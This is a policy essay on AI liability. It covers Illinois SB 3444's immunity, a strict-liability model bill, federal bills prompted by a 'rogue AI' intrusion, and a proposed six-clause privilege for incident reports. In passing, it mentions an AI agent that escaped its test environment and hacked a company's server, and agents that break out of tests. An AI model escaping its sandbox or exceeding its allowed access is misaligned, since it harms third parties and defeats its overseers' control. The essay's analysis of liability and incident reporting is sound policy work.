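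Consistent rules would save companies money, but they do not have to be lenient, since Congress could replace 50 state standards with a single strict one. The argument that immunity protects access to useful models would be more convincing if liability were keeping them off the market. Manufacturers withheld the swine flu vaccine in 1976 until Congress protected them from liability, but AI companies released many advanced models in 2025 and 2026 without immunity.

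Anthropic opposed the bill. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anthropic would have received the same immunity as OpenAI, which gives its objection some weight. But it also competes on its reputation for safety, and experts told Munis the bill was unlikely to pass, so the company gave up little by opposing it.

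Two law professors also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove a developer caused harm intentionally. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped legislators write bills that would increase developers' liability, said the bill offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

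The critics are right that immunity would remove a financial reason to take precautions, as in the earlier example of the $3 million safeguard, although a large company would still have its reputation to protect. SB 3444 would have given up part of the financial incentive for very little in return, because California and New York had already passed laws requiring developers to report on safety without offering them immunity from injury claims.

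In May OpenAI changed its position. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's safe harbor and that some people had mistaken its silence on that provision for an endorsement (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). The Senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments Committee on May 22 after the bill had missed several deadlines, and the legislature's record showed no later action as of June (*SB3444*, 2026).

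OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed another bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. It requires leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to have independent auditors check every year that the developers follow those plans, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audit requirement begins in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that state officials will enforce the law and that it gives individuals no new right to sue.

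### Proposals to increase liability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill in 2026 that takes the opposite approach to SB 3444. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would treat developing the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that courts apply to blasting with explosives. Developers would owe compensation for a catastrophe however careful they had been.

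| | SB 3444 | Future of Life Institute's model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least 100 deaths, or 500 substantial injuries or illnesses |
| Other harm | At least $1 billion in property damage | More than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
| How the harm must happen | Through certain weapons, or a model's autonomous crime | Any way in which the model causes it |
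| What victims must prove | Intent or recklessness, if the developer met the conditions | That the model caused the harm |
| If the model acted on its own | The developer may be immune | The developer cannot use this as a defense |

The model bill would count deaths and injuries from a developer's models over 12 months, as well as those from a single event. If several developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. That developer could then seek a share from the others.

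Strict liability could make some incident reports less risky to write. In the earlier example of the escaped agent, the lab feared that admitting to the two ignored alerts could help the logistics company prove negligence. Under strict liability, the company would not have to prove negligence, so the admission would matter less. But the report could still show that the lab's agent had caused the damage, and the model bill would apply only to much larger disasters.

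The model bill also exempts many contributors from its strict liability, including universities and unaffiliated suppliers of datasets, evaluation tools and software libraries. A lab that donated a simple fraud filter would not become strictly liable for a catastrophe that another lab's model caused. But a developer that published an advanced model for safety researchers to study would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or modified version over the next five years. Some developers would probably stop publishing such models.

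Members of Congress also pressed for more liability after the Hugging Face intrusion. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) argued that AI developers should pay for faulty products as other manufacturers do. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that several senators wanted both civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models.

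The next day, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions.

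That standard could affect whether labs join an incident exchange. If another member warned a lab that a certain kind of agent breaks out of test environments, the warning could later help prove that the lab had reason to know. This would give the lab a strong incentive to act on the warning, but a cautious lawyer might prefer that the lab never receive it. A privilege that covered only the sender's report would not solve this problem.

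Other proposals would also help injured people sue:

- Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.
- A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, and would stop companies from using contracts to waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes.
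- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It was still a draft in October, when Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, covered its release.

Some AI companies are using contracts to limit their liability. One large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Like an open-source license, those terms cannot bind a stranger whose server the AI damages.

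### Does the contribution need a shield?

SB 3444 and the Future of Life Institute's bill differ on who should pay for a disaster, and neither protects a lab that tells others about a near miss. Experience in other industries suggests eight conditions that a shield for such contributions should meet.

**A shield is justified only if liability is what blocks the contribution.** To test this, an exchange could ask its members which reports they withheld over the past year and why, then have an independent researcher interview their lawyers. But labs benefit from blaming liability, and a legislature that waits for firm proof may not get it before a disaster. It should therefore require more proof for shields that take more from injured people. Interviews with lawyers might justify keeping a lab's analysis out of court, but canceling a $40 million claim would require much stronger evidence.

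**A shield is justified only if payment or a mandate could not get the same information as cheaply.** Information about near misses during testing often meets this condition because regulators have trouble detecting them. Proposed mandates may also leave them out. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days but exclude those that happen during structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion began in such a test.

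A shield can look cheaper than it is because its cost to injured people doesn't appear in a government budget. Suppose a privilege reduces the value of 200 claims a year by an average of $50,000, so injured people lose $10 million. If the government could get equally frank reports by paying 20 labs $300,000 each, it would spend $6 million. The argument for a shield is that labs may not report as frankly for payment alone.

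### What should remain open to injured people?

**The shield should cover only sharing liability.** A lab should not escape a claim over an intrusion because it later described the intrusion to its competitors. But a shield this narrow may attract the least useful reports. The lab in the earlier example had more to fear from the $40 million claim over the intrusion than from the $5 million claim over its report, and companies that disclosed environmental violations mostly reported minor ones. A legislature could therefore require reports of serious incidents, which are harder to hide because they usually have outside victims. The shield could then be used mainly to encourage reports of near misses and frank explanations of what went wrong.

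**Injured people must be able to prove the facts from sources the shield doesn't cover.** The hospital privilege, for example, protects the hospital's analysis for a safety organization but not the patient's chart. Someone harmed by an AI system may find the same right less useful, because the lab controls the logs and the victim may not know they exist. The law should therefore make the lab keep its original records and give injured people a list of them. This would add to the lab's costs and help some people sue it, so some labs might decide not to take part.

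**Reckless firms and those that conceal information should lose protection.** Otherwise, a lab could ignore an obvious danger, send a report to the exchange and keep its own account of the danger from a jury. Both the RISE Act and SB 3444 exclude recklessness, though SB 3444 has no general exclusion for concealing an incident. The recklessness exclusion creates uncertainty, since almost any plaintiff can allege recklessness and a lawyer cannot be sure whether a court would consider two ignored alerts reckless. A judge could reduce this uncertainty by asking the plaintiff for other evidence of recklessness before reading the report in private. Some reckless labs would still stay silent, so other labs would not learn from their mistakes.

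**Injured people need a realistic way to get paid.** A compensation fund is of little use to them if it rejects nearly everyone, as the program for COVID-19 products has done, and so is a lawsuit against a company with no money. A legislature could require contributors to carry insurance, as the SAFETY Act does, but a small safety startup might leave the exchange if it had to buy $25 million of coverage. The requirement makes most sense when a shield caps or bars injury claims. If the shield doesn't limit those claims, the legislature can decide separately whether all AI developers need insurance.

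### What should the contributor do in return?

**The contributor should fix the problem and warn the people it affects.** In the escaped-agent example, telling twelve competitors does not help the logistics company while its server remains open to attack. The company would learn from a warning whom to sue, which is a real drawback for the lab, but silence could leave the company open to a second intrusion.

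The timing of disclosure is harder to set because a public warning can help attackers if it appears before a repair is ready. The lab should therefore warn the affected company privately first and tell the public later. A lab that cannot fix every copy of a published model should correct the version it distributes and warn the users it can reach. The RISE Act's 30-day period would be too long for a flaw that attackers are already using.

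The shield should expire unless there is evidence that it worked. An independent reviewer could examine whether labs shared explanations they would previously have withheld, whether other labs fixed problems as a result, and whether injured people lost valid claims. The number of reports would be a poor measure, partly because it can rise when AI systems cause more incidents.

Expiry dates make lawyers cautious, as the repeated short extensions of the 2015 cybersecurity law show. A legislature can limit this problem by permanently protecting reports that labs share before the deadline and by scheduling the review at least a year before it. The legislature might still let a useful law expire because of an unrelated political dispute. But a permanent shield could last for decades without anyone showing that it led labs to share more reports.

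### Three shields compared

The table applies these conditions to SB 3444, the November 2026 advice to federal agencies and a narrow privilege for incident reports.

| Condition | SB 3444 | November advice | Narrow reporting privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability blocks the contribution | Unlikely, since labs released models without immunity | Possible, but officials published no evidence | Plausible from interviews with breach lawyers, but untested in AI |
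| Payment or a mandate would not work as cheaply | No, since other states required safety reports without immunity | Unclear | Probably true of near misses and frank explanations |
| Covers only sharing liability | No | No, it appears to cover agency action over the incident itself | Yes |
| Facts stay provable | Yes, but most claims would fail anyway | Yes | Yes, if the lab keeps its records |
| Excludes recklessness and concealment | Recklessness only | Not stated | Yes |
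| Requires repairs and warnings | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Leaves a route to payment | Not from a developer that qualifies, unless it was reckless or acted intentionally | Yes, private lawsuits continue | Yes, though a lab may be unable to pay |
| Expires unless data support it | No | Lasts 12 months, possibly longer, with no announced test | Yes |

SB 3444 fails most of the conditions. Better drafting could not fix its main problem, which is that it grants immunity in exchange for documents that a state can simply require. The November advice is harder to judge because the officials did not publish its terms. An agency could meet several more conditions by protecting only companies that warn others, repair the flaw and preserve their records.

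### A reporting privilege in six clauses

A legislature could write the narrow privilege along these lines:

1. **Protected analysis.** Nobody may obtain, or use as evidence in a civil case, an analysis that a firm writes for a recognized exchange about an AI incident or near miss. Nobody may sue the firm for sharing the analysis in good faith if the firm first removed personal data and the names of affected organizations.
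2. **Open facts.** Logs, alerts, messages, test results and employees' testimony remain available under the ordinary rules. The firm must keep its records for six years and give a list of them to anyone with a plausible claim.
3. **Warning and repair.** The firm must privately warn affected people and organizations within 72 hours of identifying them. Within 30 days, it must fix the problem or explain to the exchange why it cannot.
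4. **Loss of protection.** A firm loses the privilege if it caused the harm recklessly or intentionally, lied in its analysis, or destroyed or hid records. A judge may read the analysis privately to decide, but only after seeing other evidence of misconduct.
5. **Other duties and claims.** The firm must still file every report that the law requires, and those reports are not privileged. Injured people keep all their claims over the incident, with no limit on damages.
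6. **Expiry.** The privilege ends after five years unless the legislature renews it following an independent review. Analyses that firms have already shared remain protected.

Under these clauses, the logistics company would learn of the intrusion within 72 hours of the lab identifying it as the victim. It could bring its $40 million claim, see from the list that alert logs exist, and question the engineers who ignored the alerts. A jury would not see the lab's analysis of why the engineers ignored them unless a judge found that doing so was reckless. The lab would have no protection against the $5 million claim, because it named the company in its report. The company would still have to prove that the disclosure was unlawful and caused its loss.

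The fourth clause would probably worry the lab's lawyer most. The lawyer might approve a full report if the engineers had merely misunderstood the alerts, but might still advise the lab to write nothing if an executive had told them to ignore the alerts and finish the test. The clauses would do little to obtain reports in the worst cases, so the fifth clause preserves mandatory reporting.

Congress would have to enact the privilege for it to apply in every American court. If only Illinois adopted it, a federal court hearing a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could order the lab to hand over the analysis, because federal courts apply federal privilege rules to federal claims.

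### What would different legislators change?

A legislator who shares Lummis's priorities would probably drop the restriction that limits the shield to liability for sharing, because her RISE Act bars claims for the injury itself. The bill also has no expiry date and no fund for clients who cannot recover damages from a professional. It excludes recklessness from its protection and requires developers to disclose new failures, so those two conditions might survive a compromise.

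Legislators who mainly worry about Chinese competition might drop the requirement to show that liability is blocking contributions. They could argue, as OpenAI did in 2025, that a patchwork of state rules risks slowing American companies. They might add that gathering evidence would take too long.

Hawley said at the September hearing that AI companies should not get an antitrust exemption or write their own rules, so he might reject any new protection for them. Senator Andy Kim warned at the same hearing that voluntary measures were not enough to protect critical infrastructure, and several senators supported more public reporting. These senators might replace the voluntary privilege with a duty to publish incident reports. This duty would give injured people and researchers more information about reported incidents, but it would also give labs more reason not to record what went wrong.

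Supporters of strict liability could offer labs stronger protection for their safety analysis in exchange. If victims no longer had to prove negligence, a lab's admissions would matter less to their claims, so Congress could protect the lab's analysis more firmly with less harm to those claims. It could even drop the exclusion for recklessness, except where victims seek punitive damages. The trade would not work as well under the AI Agent Accountability Act, which makes a developer's liability depend on what it knew or should have known.

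Legislators also disagree about state law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Trahan and California Republican Jay Obernolte, would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan outlined a revised version in November that would let states keep stricter rules. Senate negotiators have discussed legislation that would block some state laws and require developers to show that they take reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A national reporting privilege could override state discovery rules without canceling state-law claims.

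President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI companies. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. Democrats would therefore need Republican votes to override a veto.
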